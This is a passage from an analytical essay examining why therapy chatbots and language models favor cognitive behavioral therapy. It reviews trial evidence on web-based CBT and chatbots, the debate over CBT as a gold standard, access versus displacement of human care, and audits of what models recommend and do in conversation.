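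Sonnet lost points mainly for adding a safety check to the exercise, despite an instruction not to offer crisis resources unless the danger was imminent. This may not have been a mistake. If Peter told his counselor that he had been thinking of hurting himself, and the counselor only asked for evidence that nobody wanted him around, a supervisor would be alarmed, because a reply can be unsafe even when it follows the protocol perfectly.

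Some evidence from human therapy suggests that comfort during exposure does harm. The review *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* describes a study in which children who sought safety during exposure, for example by looking for the exits or repeatedly asking for reassurance, improved less than others. But children with more stubborn anxiety may ask for more reassurance. In *Making Sense of Non-Response*, an interview study of people whose obsessive-compulsive disorder had not responded to exposure, one participant recalled feeling no fear because the therapist "gave me safety". Neither study randomly varied the amount of reassurance, so neither can show that reassurance caused the poor results.

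Even if it did, this would be a reason to follow the protocol closely when automating exposure, not a reason to automate exposure first. A treatment that a few kind words can spoil seems risky to hand to a chatbot. Badly timed comfort could also spoil a session with no protocol, for example if a model tried to cheer Peter up whenever he mentioned his brother. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) similarly argues that training for helpfulness and engagement works against the friction that good therapy often needs, but its remedy is to align models with the common factors.

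Exposure also fits poorly with the view that developers simply follow the evidence. Stade and colleagues point out that it has strong support as a treatment for anxiety but rarely appears in popular anxiety apps. They suspect that developers fear putting users off or getting into legal trouble. The selection argument doesn't explain this gap either, since exposure to a specific fear is fairly easy to write down as steps.

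### The dispute over the gold standard

The defenders' other argument is that CBT has the most evidence, but psychologists disagreed about the value of that evidence well before conversational language models existed. In 2017, Falk Leichsenring and Christiane Steinert argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that CBT does not deserve to be called the gold standard of psychotherapy (the psychiatrist David Gratzer quotes their essay at length on his blog). David, Cristea and Hofmann (2018) replied in *Why Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Is the Current Gold Standard of Psychotherapy* that CBT is the best standard available, though not the best imaginable. They argued that it is the most researched therapy, that no other has proved systematically superior, and that its theory fits what psychologists know about how thoughts affect emotions.

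David and colleagues concede that many CBT trials used weak comparisons, but say that about 34 depression trials and 25 anxiety trials compared CBT with a placebo pill or usual care, and that hardly any other therapy has nearly as many. They also object to treating a therapy as CBT's equal because a trial found the two equivalent. If therapies that differ by less than 0.25 standard deviations count as equivalent, therapy B could be 0.2 worse than CBT and still pass. Therapy C could then pass in a comparison with B while being 0.2 worse than B and 0.4 worse than CBT. All three authors describe themselves as active promoters of evidence-based psychotherapy with training in CBT, and Hofmann is a paid expert for SilverCloud Health, which sells digital CBT.

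The critics' main reply is that more trials do not mean a larger benefit. Leichsenring and Steinert noted that more than 80% of the anxiety trials and 44% of the depression trials had compared CBT with waiting lists, and that only 17% of all trials were of high quality. David and colleagues cite the same 17% as a strength, because most other therapies have fewer good trials. In the high-quality trials, CBT had large effects only against waiting lists, and its effects against usual care were between 0.30 and 0.45. In *"Gold Standards," Plurality and Monocultures* (Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues, 2018), the critics accept that CBT has more trials and probably more good ones. But they add that only about half of patients respond to it, and that its measured effects have stagnated for anxiety and declined for depression over the decades.

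Newer figures partly support both sides. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (Cuijpers and colleagues, 2025) pooled 375 trials with 32,968 patients, a large body of evidence for psychotherapy. Effect sizes were above 0.94 in trials that compared the therapy with waiting lists, and ranged from 0.22 to 1.13, depending on the disorder, in trials that compared it with usual care. According to *One therapy, many disorders*, a National Elf Service commentary on the study, correcting for unpublished results reduced the effects but did not remove them.

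A simple calculation shows what extra trials can and can't do. A trial with 100 people, half in each group, estimates an effect size with a standard error of about 0.2. Pooling *k* such trials divides the error by the square root of *k*, so 25 trials bring it down to 0.04 and 4 trials to 0.1. If two therapies both have an estimated effect of 0.4, the 95% intervals are roughly

25 trials: 0.32 to 0.48

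4 trials: 0.20 to 0.60.

A cautious company could reasonably choose the therapy with 25 trials, because it is less likely to turn out much worse than expected. But the therapy with 4 trials is just as likely to be the better one. Pooling trials also doesn't remove an error they all share. If comparing a therapy with a waiting list inflates each result by 0.3, the average of 25 such trials is inflated by 0.3.

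So the evidence supports CBT as a sensible default, which is less than its defenders often claim. To show that patients benefit from the preference for protocols, they would need trials in which software delivers both a protocol and a bona fide alternative, and patients do better with the protocol. Such trials would have to be large, since most comparisons between serious therapies have found small differences. Results from human therapists can't replace these trials, and there is less evidence on chatbots than one would expect from CBT's reputation. Suhas and colleagues cite a review in which half of the studies of rule-based chatbots tested clinical efficacy, compared with 16% of the studies of language-model chatbots.

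The claim about fidelity needs its own trial. Researchers could randomly assign patients to exposure software that strictly follows the protocol or to a version that can also comfort them, with clinicians on hand in both groups. If the patients who got comfort recovered just as well, low fidelity scores like those in the experiment by Suhas and colleagues would be no reason to worry.

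## The view that reaching more people matters more than the choice of therapy

Peter was lucky to find a counselor within a week. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab built the therapy chatbot Therabot, says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If each provider could treat 100 patients a year, treating them all would take 16 years.

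People who put access first point to this shortage and also assume that serious therapies differ little in how well they work, which psychologists still dispute. If they are right on both points, it matters little to Peter whether he fills in a thought record or talks about his brother, while someone who gets no help may lose a lot. Developers should then automate whichever therapy they can bring to the most people, and ease of automation, which the critics treat as a source of bias, becomes a good reason to pick a method.

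The second premise doesn't quite extend to automated programs, because the comparisons behind it are mostly between therapies given by trained people. Even if CBT therapists and psychodynamic therapists get the same results, a program may do less good than either. The access argument can still hold, because a weak treatment can help more people in total if it reaches enough of them.

### Reach times effect

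Imagine that therapy A, given by therapists, reaches 100 people and adds 20 recoveries per 100, on top of those who would have recovered anyway. Program B reaches 1,000 people and adds 5 per 100. The extra recoveries are

A: 100 × 0.20 = 20

B: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50.

B is a quarter as effective as A but still produces two and a half times as many recoveries. It leads to more recoveries than A whenever it reaches more than four times as many people, which doesn't look difficult when there are 1,600 patients per provider.

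The weak point in the case for B is that it depends on an accurate estimate of a small effect, 0.05, and bias in the trials can easily be that large. If researchers have overestimated both effects by four recoveries per 100 people, A still produces 16 recoveries, but B drops from 50 to 10.

The effect also has to be averaged over everyone who gets the program, including those who quit after a day, and compared with what all these people would otherwise have had. A waiting list is roughly the right comparison for people who would otherwise get nothing, while usual care is the right one for people who already see a doctor about depression.

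### Web-based CBT, with and without a guide

Researchers tested this kind of program for years before chatbots became common. Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021), in *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, collected the original patient records from 39 randomized trials and analyzed 8,107 people from 36 of them. These records let them check who benefited, which they couldn't have learned from published averages. In guided programs, a professional or a trained layperson gave some therapeutic support, for example by message. Unguided programs had at most automated reminders and technical help.

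The outcome was the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. By the end of treatment, scores were lower than in the comparison groups by this many points:

| Compared with | Guided program | Unguided program |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Usual care | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Scores had a standard deviation between 5 and 6 points, so the 0.9-point difference is an effect size of about 0.16. If half the people in usual care would recover, a shift of that size would add about six recoveries per 100. Program B is therefore a fairly realistic picture of unguided web-based CBT for people who already have a doctor. People who would otherwise get no care may gain more.

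A guide improved results by 0.8 points on average. In guided programs, 48% of people responded, meaning their symptoms fell by at least half, compared with 37% in unguided ones. But the gap depended on how depressed people were at the start. For people with mild symptoms (5 to 9 points), a guide made little or no difference. Among those with moderately severe depression (15 to 19 points), 55% responded with a guide and 40% without. Six months after people entered the trials, Karyotaki and colleagues no longer found a significant difference between guided and unguided programs, though only eight trials had followed people that long.

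They suggest giving unguided programs to people with mild symptoms and saving the guides for everyone else. This would let the available guides reach many more of the people who need them, especially since they found no strong evidence that it mattered whether the guide was a licensed therapist, a psychology student or a layperson.

Guides may help partly by keeping people in treatment. Participants completed 76% of the sessions in guided programs and 54% in unguided ones. *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression* (2018) summarizes an older review by Richards and Richardson, which put completion rates at 72% with a therapist's guidance, 65% with staff who gave only administrative support, and 26% with no support. These rates come from different trials with different patients, so they can't show that administrative support is almost as good as a therapist's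 guidance.

All of this evidence is getting old. Karyotaki and colleagues included trials published up to January 2019 and excluded programs that ran only on smartphones, like Peter's. Their estimate for unguided programs may also be somewhat high. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2021) pooled 34 depression trials and found an effect size of 0.31, which fell to 0.22 after corrections for biased and missing studies.

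Ordinary clinics report much larger improvements, but their figures include patients who would have recovered without the program, because the studies had no control groups. *Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care for Adults* (2020) reports that patients with depression improved by 1.78 standard deviations in guided programs. These studies are more useful as a check for harm, and they found that 2.9% of patients got worse on average.

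### Web-based CBT in British general practice

In REEACT, a large British trial, Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues tested adding such programs to ordinary primary care (*Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care*, 2015). They recruited 691 adults with depression from 83 general practices between 2009 and 2011. Everyone got usual care from their doctor. One group was also offered Beating the Blues, a commercial program with eight main sessions, and another was also offered MoodGYM, a free program with six. Technicians phoned weekly to encourage people and sort out technical problems, but gave no therapy. The trial excluded people who had recently lost someone, so Peter might not have qualified.

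Four months later, 50% of the Beating the Blues group still scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, as did 49% of the MoodGYM group and 44% of the patients with usual care alone. None of these differences was significant. At 12 months, fewer patients scored that high in the MoodGYM group than with usual care (30% against 40%), but by 24 months the difference was no longer significant.

Most patients barely used the programs. About four in five logged in at least once, but the median patient completed two of the eight sessions of Beating the Blues or one of the six in MoodGYM. Of those who started, only 18% finished Beating the Blues and 16% finished MoodGYM. The average patient answered only about three of the weekly calls.

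Gilbody and colleagues think this low use, rather than any fault in the therapy, explains the result. They may be right, but a doctor deciding whether to offer the program can expect patients to quit too. The distinction matters more to developers, who might be able to build a program people want to return to. Knowles, Lovell and colleagues (2015) interviewed 36 of the participants for *Patient experience of computerised therapy for depression in primary care*. Some could not accept therapy without human contact, while others liked the anonymity and choosing their own hours.

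REEACT often discourages people who hope that software will solve the shortage, but it doesn't prove them wrong. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, three times the effect of program B. At four months, the result for MoodGYM was compatible with anything from about 11 fewer depressed patients per 100 to about 11 more. Reliably detecting a difference of five per 100 would take roughly 1,500 people in each group. In the usual-care group, 84% of patients took medication for depression during the first year, and 19% said they had used computerized CBT anyway, so the trial provides little evidence about people who have no doctor to go to.

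### CBT chatbots

A program that holds a conversation might keep people's interest for longer. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) pooled ten randomized trials with 1,301 people in the newest meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*. They repeated their search in August 2026 and found no more trials that qualified. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than the comparison conditions did, but made no difference to anxiety. In the two trials that compared a chatbot with conventional care, the effect on depression was 0.09 standard deviations and not significant. Yuan and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

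Hang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, found a similar result in 15 trials, many of them the same. The effect on depression was 0.36, and the small effect on anxiety was no longer significant after a correction for unpublished studies. Both teams suggest that chatbots do little for anxiety because hardly any include exposure. However, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, found an effect of 0.37 on anxiety among adolescents and young adults in a broader set of trials not limited to CBT.

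The 0.40 for depression is probably too high. When Yuan and colleagues split the trials by type of chatbot, they got 0.25 for those that select stored replies and 0.27 for those that generate new ones. These two numbers can't average to 0.40, so the subgroup figures apparently come from a method that gives large trials more weight. In the largest trial, with 487 adults in Malawi, the effect was only 0.07 and not significant. Malawi has very few therapists, so the case for reaching more people should be strongest in places like it.

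The effect also seems to vary with age. It was 0.58 in trials with young adults and 0.17 in trials with middle-aged people like Peter. Only two of the ten trials used chatbots that generate their replies, so these averages mostly reflect an older technology.

### When software displaces human care

The main objection to the access argument is that cheap programs may take the place of human therapy, or become the only thing poorer patients can get. In the example, B's users would otherwise have had no treatment. Now let a health service close therapy A and move its 100 patients to B, as part of the 1,000 people B reaches. The extra recoveries are:

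| What the service offers | The 100 patients with access to A | The other 900 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A for the 100, B for the rest | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| B for everyone | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The 100 patients have 15 fewer recoveries, but the total still rises from 20 to 50, so a manager who looks only at the total would call the change a success. A defender of the closure could answer that therapists are expensive and the savings might bring B to still more people. B would have to reach another 300 people to make up for the 15 lost recoveries, and the people who recovered would not be the ones who lost out.

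How much the 100 lose depends on what replaces their therapist. *Psychological Treatment of Depression in Primary Care* (2019) describes a comparison of 155 trials of CBT for depression that found no significant difference between individual therapy, group therapy, telephone therapy and self-help guided by a professional. Patients who move to a well-guided program may therefore lose little on average. The risk is greater when the replacement is unguided, particularly for people with severe symptoms.

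At the time of the REEACT trial, English guidelines recommended computerized CBT as a first step, with more intensive treatment available later for people who didn't improve. But under this arrangement, patients who give up on the program have to come back and ask for more treatment.

The REEACT trial's records contain some of the best evidence on whether computer programs keep patients out of talking therapy. Over 12 months, 13% of patients with usual care alone used the National Health Service's talking-therapy service, compared with 5% of those offered Beating the Blues and 7% of those offered MoodGYM. Gilbody and colleagues describe service use as similar across the groups, but combining the two computer groups gives a gap with usual care of about 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 12. Because the trial assigned patients at random, the offer of a program may itself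 have kept some of them out of talking therapy.

That reading needs caution because the comparison was unplanned, it covers only one of several services, and slightly more patients in the computer groups saw a counselor. The talking-therapy service also offered computerized CBT at many sites, so some usual-care patients may have gone there for the same kind of program.

In March 2026, 2,400 mental health workers at the US health system Kaiser Permanente went on strike for a day, partly over changes to how it screens new patients. In NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026), one striking social worker said that unlicensed operators following a script, or an online visit, had replaced the 10 to 15 minutes that patients used to get with a licensed clinician. At one site, the team had shrunk from nine to three. Kaiser said that its use of AI does not replace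 clinical expertise, and that it was evaluating but not yet using tools from Limbic, a company with a CBT chatbot. An official of the American Psychological Association told NPR that she had not yet seen AI replace any jobs in mental health care. If the workers' account is right, Kaiser was able to replace licensed staff by using a script, without any AI.

Patients may also leave human care on their own. Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 American adults under 50 in October 2025. Of the 511 who had used AI for mental health support and had ever seen a professional, 28.4% said they had seen professionals less often since they began using AI. Some of them may have recovered, finished a course of therapy or lost their insurance, and the survey can't separate these reasons from a switch to AI. The American Psychological Association surveyed more than 1,200 psychologists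 for *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* (2026). Its results suggest that many patients use AI alongside therapy, but psychologists mostly hear from the patients who stayed in therapy.

People who have no therapist use AI differently. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, 81% of participants not in care agreed that AI substitutes for some support they would otherwise seek, compared with 56% of those in care. Participants in care were more likely to use AI to prepare for therapy sessions. About 16% said AI was their only source of support. In a small Verasight poll from September 2025, *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, 17.5% said they would have no one else to talk to.

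A 21-year-old participant in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* said a description of someone who couldn't afford therapy was "almost exactly my experience", and sometimes felt worse for having turned to an AI. Trials offer little guidance on how well software works for people in this position. Karyotaki and colleagues note that few studies of web-based CBT included disadvantaged people, and in the trials they pooled, participants without a job had worse outcomes. A chatbot doesn't take a therapist away from someone who never had one, but it could still do harm if an insurer or a government used it as a reason not to pay for therapy. Surveys of users would not detect that harm.

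## How far chatbots and language models favor cognitive behavioral therapy

Critics of automation, defenders of structured treatment and people who put access first mostly agree that software favors CBT, but they disagree about why and whether it matters. How much software favors CBT depends on what one counts. If Peter searches an app store for help with his mood, he will probably find an app that says it uses CBT. If he asks a language model which therapy to try, the answer will depend on how he describes his problem, and for grief it may well be supportive counseling. If he just tells the model about his brother, it may respond mostly with sympathy and use little CBT.

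### Apps and studies of chatbots

*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) gives the widest count of studies, covering 14 systematic reviews and meta-analyses. Of these, 12 reported the type of therapy used. Cognitive behavioral therapy appeared in all 12 and was the majority approach in 7.

CBT's appearance in every review is weak evidence that chatbots favor it. The reviews covered about 13 studies each on average, so even if only one chatbot in five used CBT, a typical review would have roughly a 95% chance of including one. The share of studies using CBT is more informative, and it varies a lot. In two reviews, all ten studies used CBT, while in a review of early chatbots, from 2007 to 2017, only 2 of 11 clearly did. Across the 12 reviews, 96 of 162 entries (59%) involved at least some CBT.

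That total counts many studies more than once. The 14 reviews list 195 studies between them, but only 107 different ones. Tieu and colleagues measure the overlap by dividing the number of repeat listings by the number there would be if every review had included every study:

(195 − 107) / (14 × 107 − 107) = 88 / 1,391 ≈ 6.3%.

The overlap between the reviews is rated moderate, though it reaches 44% for some pairs. It doesn't distort CBT's share if all kinds of study recur equally often. But suppose that 50 of the 107 studies used CBT and appeared in an average of 2.4 reviews each, while the others appeared in 1.3. CBT studies would then account for about 120 of the 195 appearances, or 62%, despite being fewer than half of the studies. Products also recur. One of the reviews in which every study used CBT covers only three chatbots: Woebot, Wysa and Youper.

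The choice of reviews also favored CBT. Tieu and colleagues wanted chatbots that use evidence-based techniques, giving "CBT-informed strategies" as an example, and excluded those that only provide information. A companion chatbot that people use for comfort but that follows no recognized therapy would have had little chance of being included. The 59% is therefore closer to CBT's share of chatbots that follow a recognized therapy than to its share of all chatbots people use for support.

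Other features of the count lower the figure. Some reviews list problem-solving therapy or acceptance and commitment therapy separately from CBT, although many psychologists place both in the CBT family. Others have categories such as "integrated" or "eclectic", which may include some CBT.

Two surveys of app stores, both from before large language models were common in such products, found higher shares. Haque and Rubya (2023), in *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps*, examined ten popular apps and concluded that all ten used CBT to some extent and eight also used mindfulness. Only four of the app descriptions named the techniques used, so Haque and Rubya inferred the techniques of the other six from their descriptions and from trying the apps. They seem to have counted apps as CBT too readily, since they included Ada, which screens for symptoms, and Chai, a companion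 app for which they list no mental health concern.

Lin, Martinengo and colleagues (2023), in *Scope, Characteristics, Behavior Change Techniques, and Quality of Conversational Agents*, looked more closely at what 18 chatbot apps contained. By their own account, 14 of the apps (78%) used CBT. But 5 of those lacked core CBT content, such as planning rewarding activities, rethinking unhelpful thoughts or testing beliefs in practice, which leaves 9 (50%). One app used Gestalt therapy, a humanistic approach that concentrates on present experience, and none used exposure. Emotional support was more common than any school of therapy. Fifteen apps offered it, including one that responded to sadness with an animated hug.

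Even a mild preference for CBT can frustrate a user whose problem doesn't fit it. Haque and Rubya quote an app-store reviewer who complained, "It assumes the problem is always a mental distortion", and added that the app left little room for terrible things that really happen. Peter might make the same complaint if the app asked him for evidence against his sadness.

### Research on language models

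CBT's lead among researchers depends on whether studies that name no therapy are counted. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, lists ten studies in which language models delivered, simulated or assessed some kind of support. Five involved CBT or behavioral activation, the part of CBT that gets people doing rewarding things again. For instance, researchers compared a model with human CBT therapists or had it reframe distorted thoughts. The other five included work on journaling, answers to common psychological questions, and feedback for people practicing suicide prevention in role-plays. The review names no school of therapy in its descriptions of these five. CBT accounts for all the studies with a named therapy, but only half of the total.

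An earlier scoping review, *Debate and Dilemmas Regarding Generative AI in Mental Health Care* (2024), gives a different picture. It covered 44 studies of generative AI, 13 of which dealt with support for counseling. Eight of the 13 were about responding to emotions. Six of these developed empathic chatbots, one generated jokes for use in psychiatric counseling, and one was about CareCall, a program that phones socially isolated people to check on them. The other five counseling studies produced personal recommendations, such as lifestyle changes.

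So researchers were interested in general emotional support from the start, and a count of named therapies misses most of that work. Ten studies in one review and 13 in the other are too few to show whether the field has since moved toward CBT, especially because the two reviews sorted their studies differently.

### What language models recommend

A model can also favor a therapy by recommending it. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) ran by far the largest test of this in *Curbside Chatbots*. They wrote 19 short cases. Seventeen described a condition such as depression or bulimia, and two described normal grief and ordinary stress, for which treatment is probably unnecessary. They wrote each case as a clinician's notes on a patient, as a relative's description, and as a message with typing errors from the person concerned.

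After each version came one of five questions. One asked simply what the model would recommend, and the others asked whether it would recommend any medication, therapy, procedure (such as brain stimulation) or app. Flathers and colleagues sent every combination three times to 41 models from eight developers, which produced

19 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 41 = 35,055 answers.

One of the 41 models, GPT-5.6 Luna, then identified every treatment named in the answers and labeled whether each answer recommended it or advised against it. On a test set of 200 answers, its labels for what an answer advised against matched those of human coders about as well as the coders' labels matched each other. In a second experiment, 29 of the models rated complete lists of treatments for the same cases, from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (among the first to consider). The therapy list had 69 entries.

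For each of the 17 conditions, the researchers found the option that answers named most often. The table gives the median across conditions, with the range in brackets:

| Type of treatment | Share of answers naming the top option | Options named in at least 5% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy | 84% (58–99%) | 7 |
| Medication | 60% (21–91%) | 11 |
| App or digital tool | 44% (24–71%) | 12 |
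| Procedure | 25% (11–54%) | 3 |

The models agreed on therapies much more than on drugs, but part of that gap comes from the way the researchers counted. CBT is a broad label that covers many treatments, while the medication list had 139 individual drugs. If an answer recommended "an SSRI", the usual class of antidepressant, without naming a specific drug, it counted toward none of them. The figure for medication would probably have been higher if the researchers had counted classes of drug.

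The 84% is also not a measure of how much the models favor CBT, because the top therapy varied with the condition. These were the five strongest favorites:

- dialectical behavior therapy for borderline personality disorder (98.5% of answers);
- CBT for generalized anxiety (92.5%);
- eye movement desensitization and reprocessing (EMDR) for PTSD (92.4%);
- CBT for social anxiety (92.1%);
- CBT for insomnia (91.7%).

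All 41 models recommended each of these at least some of the time. Dialectical behavior therapy grew out of CBT and adds acceptance and skills for handling intense emotions, so on a broad definition four of the five favorites belong to the CBT family. EMDR, in which patients recall a trauma while following a moving target with their eyes, usually counts as a separate therapy, but it also has a set protocol. The models seem to match a structured therapy to each diagnosis, which is better evidence of a preference for therapies with set protocols than of a preference for CBT itself.

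The models' choices of therapy largely matched their own ratings. Across all 19 cases, they gave a negative average rating to only 2 of the 132 therapies they commonly named, compared with 50 of 74 procedures. The share was higher for procedures mostly because models asked about them mentioned options they would keep for later.

An answer could name several therapies, so the 84% doesn't rule out frequent mentions of others. The list of 69 included person-centered therapy, psychodynamic therapy and psychoanalysis, so the models could have rated them, but the paper's main results don't give figures for these three. For a typical condition, only about seven therapies reached 5% of answers, so around 60 of the 69 were rare or absent. Flathers and colleagues plan to release the full set of answers, which should show whether the relational therapies were among those 60.

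The models' advice on grief is an exception to the pattern. For a person grieving normally three weeks after losing a spouse, 54% of answers named supportive psychotherapy, in which the therapist mainly listens and encourages. Models rated it +2.8, compared with +1.8 for no therapy. Another 27% named complicated grief therapy, a structured treatment, but most of those said it would be needed only if the grief persisted, or wasn't needed for now. Peter has been grieving for three months, so a model might be quicker to suggest a structured treatment to him. If he asked for an app instead, it might well suggest Calm, a meditation app named in 84% of answers about apps for the grief case.

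The models' reasons were often vague. Of the answers to the therapy question, 47% described an option as "evidence-based" and 26% described one as the "gold standard", but few cited a regulator or a clinical guideline. Psychologists still dispute what "gold standard" means, and the answers don't show whether the models learned the term from good evidence or from CBT's reputation.

The audit also can't show whether the models recommend CBT too often, because Flathers and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers. If clinicians reading the same cases also named CBT for generalized anxiety 92% of the time, the models would only be reflecting the profession. A survey of a few hundred clinicians could test this cheaply. Real users may also get different advice from the same models, because the researchers sent single messages without the instructions and memory that consumer products add.

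### What language models do in conversation

A model that recommends CBT doesn't necessarily practice it. Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026), in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, tested whether detailed guidance could get three small models to do so. They took 14 cases from role-played CBT sessions and had another model play the client for ten turns. Before each reply, the system broke the client's message down into a trigger, automatic thoughts, emotions and behavior, and added related terms from a clinical vocabulary. The model then considered three possible replies, scored them and sent the best. Each followed a different strategy:

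- validation and reflection, which acknowledges how the client feels without challenging the thought behind it;
- Socratic questioning, which helps the client examine that thought;
- an alternative perspective, which offers another way to see the situation.

In one case, a client who claimed to make no errors at work asked how they could be wrong about their coworkers. Gemma 3 without the guidance praised the client's confidence and suggested that even talented people have blind spots. When given the guidance, it asked whether the client could remember any feedback suggesting room for improvement, a response that a CBT therapist would probably prefer.

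With 14 cases and ten turns each, every model had 140 choices to make:

| Model | Validation | Socratic questioning | Alternative perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90 | 36 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30 | 109 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 115 | 25 | 0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that all three models remained biased toward validation. The table supports this for Mistral and GPT-OSS, but Gemma chose Socratic questioning more than three-quarters of the time. Eight reviewers, most with a background in psychology, read one transcript from each model without knowing which strategy it had picked. But they saw validation more clearly than questioning in Gemma's replies, and the reverse in GPT-OSS's. A reply can do both, by opening with sympathy and ending with a question. The reviewers' agreement on how strongly a reply validated the client was also little better than chance.

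The paper's other evidence for the bias is a new measure of how far the guidance changed a reply:

F = w × Δ² / (d + ε).

Here *w* is the weight of the chosen strategy, and distance measures difference in meaning. Δ is the change in the reply's distance from the client's words when the model is guided rather than unguided. The distance between the guided reply and the model's usual replies is *d*, and ε is a small allowance for the wording of the prompt. Average values of F were between 1.18% and 1.34%, which Sinha and colleagues took as a sign that the guidance had little effect on the models.

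But F is almost bound to be small because Δ is squared, and it is not the percentage of the way that a model moved toward CBT. If *w* is 1, Δ is 0.1 and the denominator is 0.5, F is 0.01 / 0.5, or 2%. Mistral showed a change of about 0.1 when it chose Socratic questioning, and the paper reports that change as statistically significant. Comparing how often each model validated clients with and without the guidance would be more informative.

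The study still suggests that knowing about CBT isn't enough to make a model use it. The three models had answered 75% to 90% of a set of CBT exam questions correctly. A fourth, DeepSeek-R1-8B, got 96%, yet in a preliminary study reviewers classed two-thirds of its replies as validation. All of these models are small and far behind the best current ones, and the larger models that Suhas and colleagues tested did well when asked to complete a CBT exercise. A model may be able to do CBT on request but still offer sympathy instead when the conversation is open-ended.

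Sinha and colleagues count validation as a CBT strategy, which makes all 420 replies CBT. Good CBT therapists do validate their clients, but so do therapists of nearly every other school, especially those who follow Carl Rogers. Excluding validation lowers the count to 185 replies, or 44%.

*Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* raises the possibility that general-purpose models follow a routine of their own when people confide in them: they validate the emotion, name it, interpret the situation and invite the person to reflect. That would resemble a brief imitation of person-centered therapy more than a CBT thought record. But the plain models that Kim and colleagues tested were also quick to offer solutions, so the default may be a mixture of sympathy and advice that doesn't match any school of therapy.

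### Scripts and language models compared

A rule-based chatbot offers CBT because somebody wrote it into the script. The same was true of most older apps that used some AI. Half of the 18 apps that Lin and colleagues tested could handle free text, but they used AI mainly to interpret messages and choose among responses, while the exercises and information stayed fixed. The app-store surveys therefore mostly measure what scriptwriters chose, which was usually CBT, or at least the CBT label.

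A general-purpose language model has no such script. Its preference for CBT and related treatments is strong when someone asks for a recommendation, but looks much weaker when someone just starts talking. Language models that developers have trained or instructed to deliver CBT fall somewhere in between, depending on how consistently they follow their instructions. The reviews of chatbot studies can't quantify these differences because they classify the systems inconsistently. Of the reviews that Tieu and colleagues collected, one classifies Woebot as a chatbot that retrieves stored replies, and another classifies it as AI-driven.

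Counting products also gives an app with a thousand users the same weight as one with a million. In the survey by Lin and colleagues, two of the 18 apps accounted for about 60% of downloads. General assistants could skew the count far more. If ten CBT apps had 100,000 users each and nine million people used one general assistant for emotional support, CBT apps would make up 91% of the products (10 of 11) but have only 10% of the users.

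To measure the preference, researchers would have to count conversations. They could draw random samples, with users' consent, from scripted apps, language models built for therapy and general assistants. Coders who didn't know which system each conversation came from would label the techniques in it. Their labels would need to cover person-centered and psychodynamic work, as well as support that belongs to no school. The researchers should report CBT's share with and without validation, since that choice alone moved the figure from 44% to 100% in the 420 replies above. With 1,000 conversations from each kind of system, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

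The coders would also have to label sessions with human therapists, many of whom practice CBT. Suppose they found CBT techniques in 70% of scripted conversations, 20% of those with general assistants and 50% of human sessions. Scripted apps would favor CBT by 20 percentage points compared with human care, while people who moved from a therapist to a general assistant would get less CBT.

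## What explains the preference: ease of automation, evidence or approval rules

Critics attribute CBT's lead in software to convenience, and defenders attribute it to evidence. Regulators and insurers may also play a part, either by naming CBT in their rules or by setting requirements that happen to suit it. The three explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
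|---|---|---|
| Ease of automation | The favored therapy changes when the technology does | Developers still choose CBT after other therapies become easy to build |
| Evidence | Developers automate other well-tested therapies in proportion to their trials | Well-tested therapies rarely become software |
| Approval rules | The preference appears where regulators or payers name the method | It appears just as strongly where they don't |

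### From ELIZA to language models

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the 1960s. It could run different scripts, and the best-known one imitated a person-centered therapist. As Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966), the program composed a reply in four steps:

1. find the highest-ranked keyword in the user's sentence;
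2. swap the pronouns, so that "my" becomes "your";
3. match the sentence to a template that splits it into parts;
4. put one or more of the parts into a stock phrase.

Suppose Peter types "My sister is worried". Because a family word follows the keyword "my", the program replies, "Tell me more about your family." If he then types "My brother died in March", it uses the next reply in the same list: "Who else in your family died in March?" Later, when he types something without a keyword, it may reply, "Earlier you said your brother died in March", which could seem attentive.

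Weizenbaum picked a therapist as ELIZA's role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world and still be credible. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) gives the example of a patient who mentions a boat ride. If the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. So the program didn't have to store facts about boats or anything else, which suited ELIZA, whose largest dictionary had about 50 keywords.

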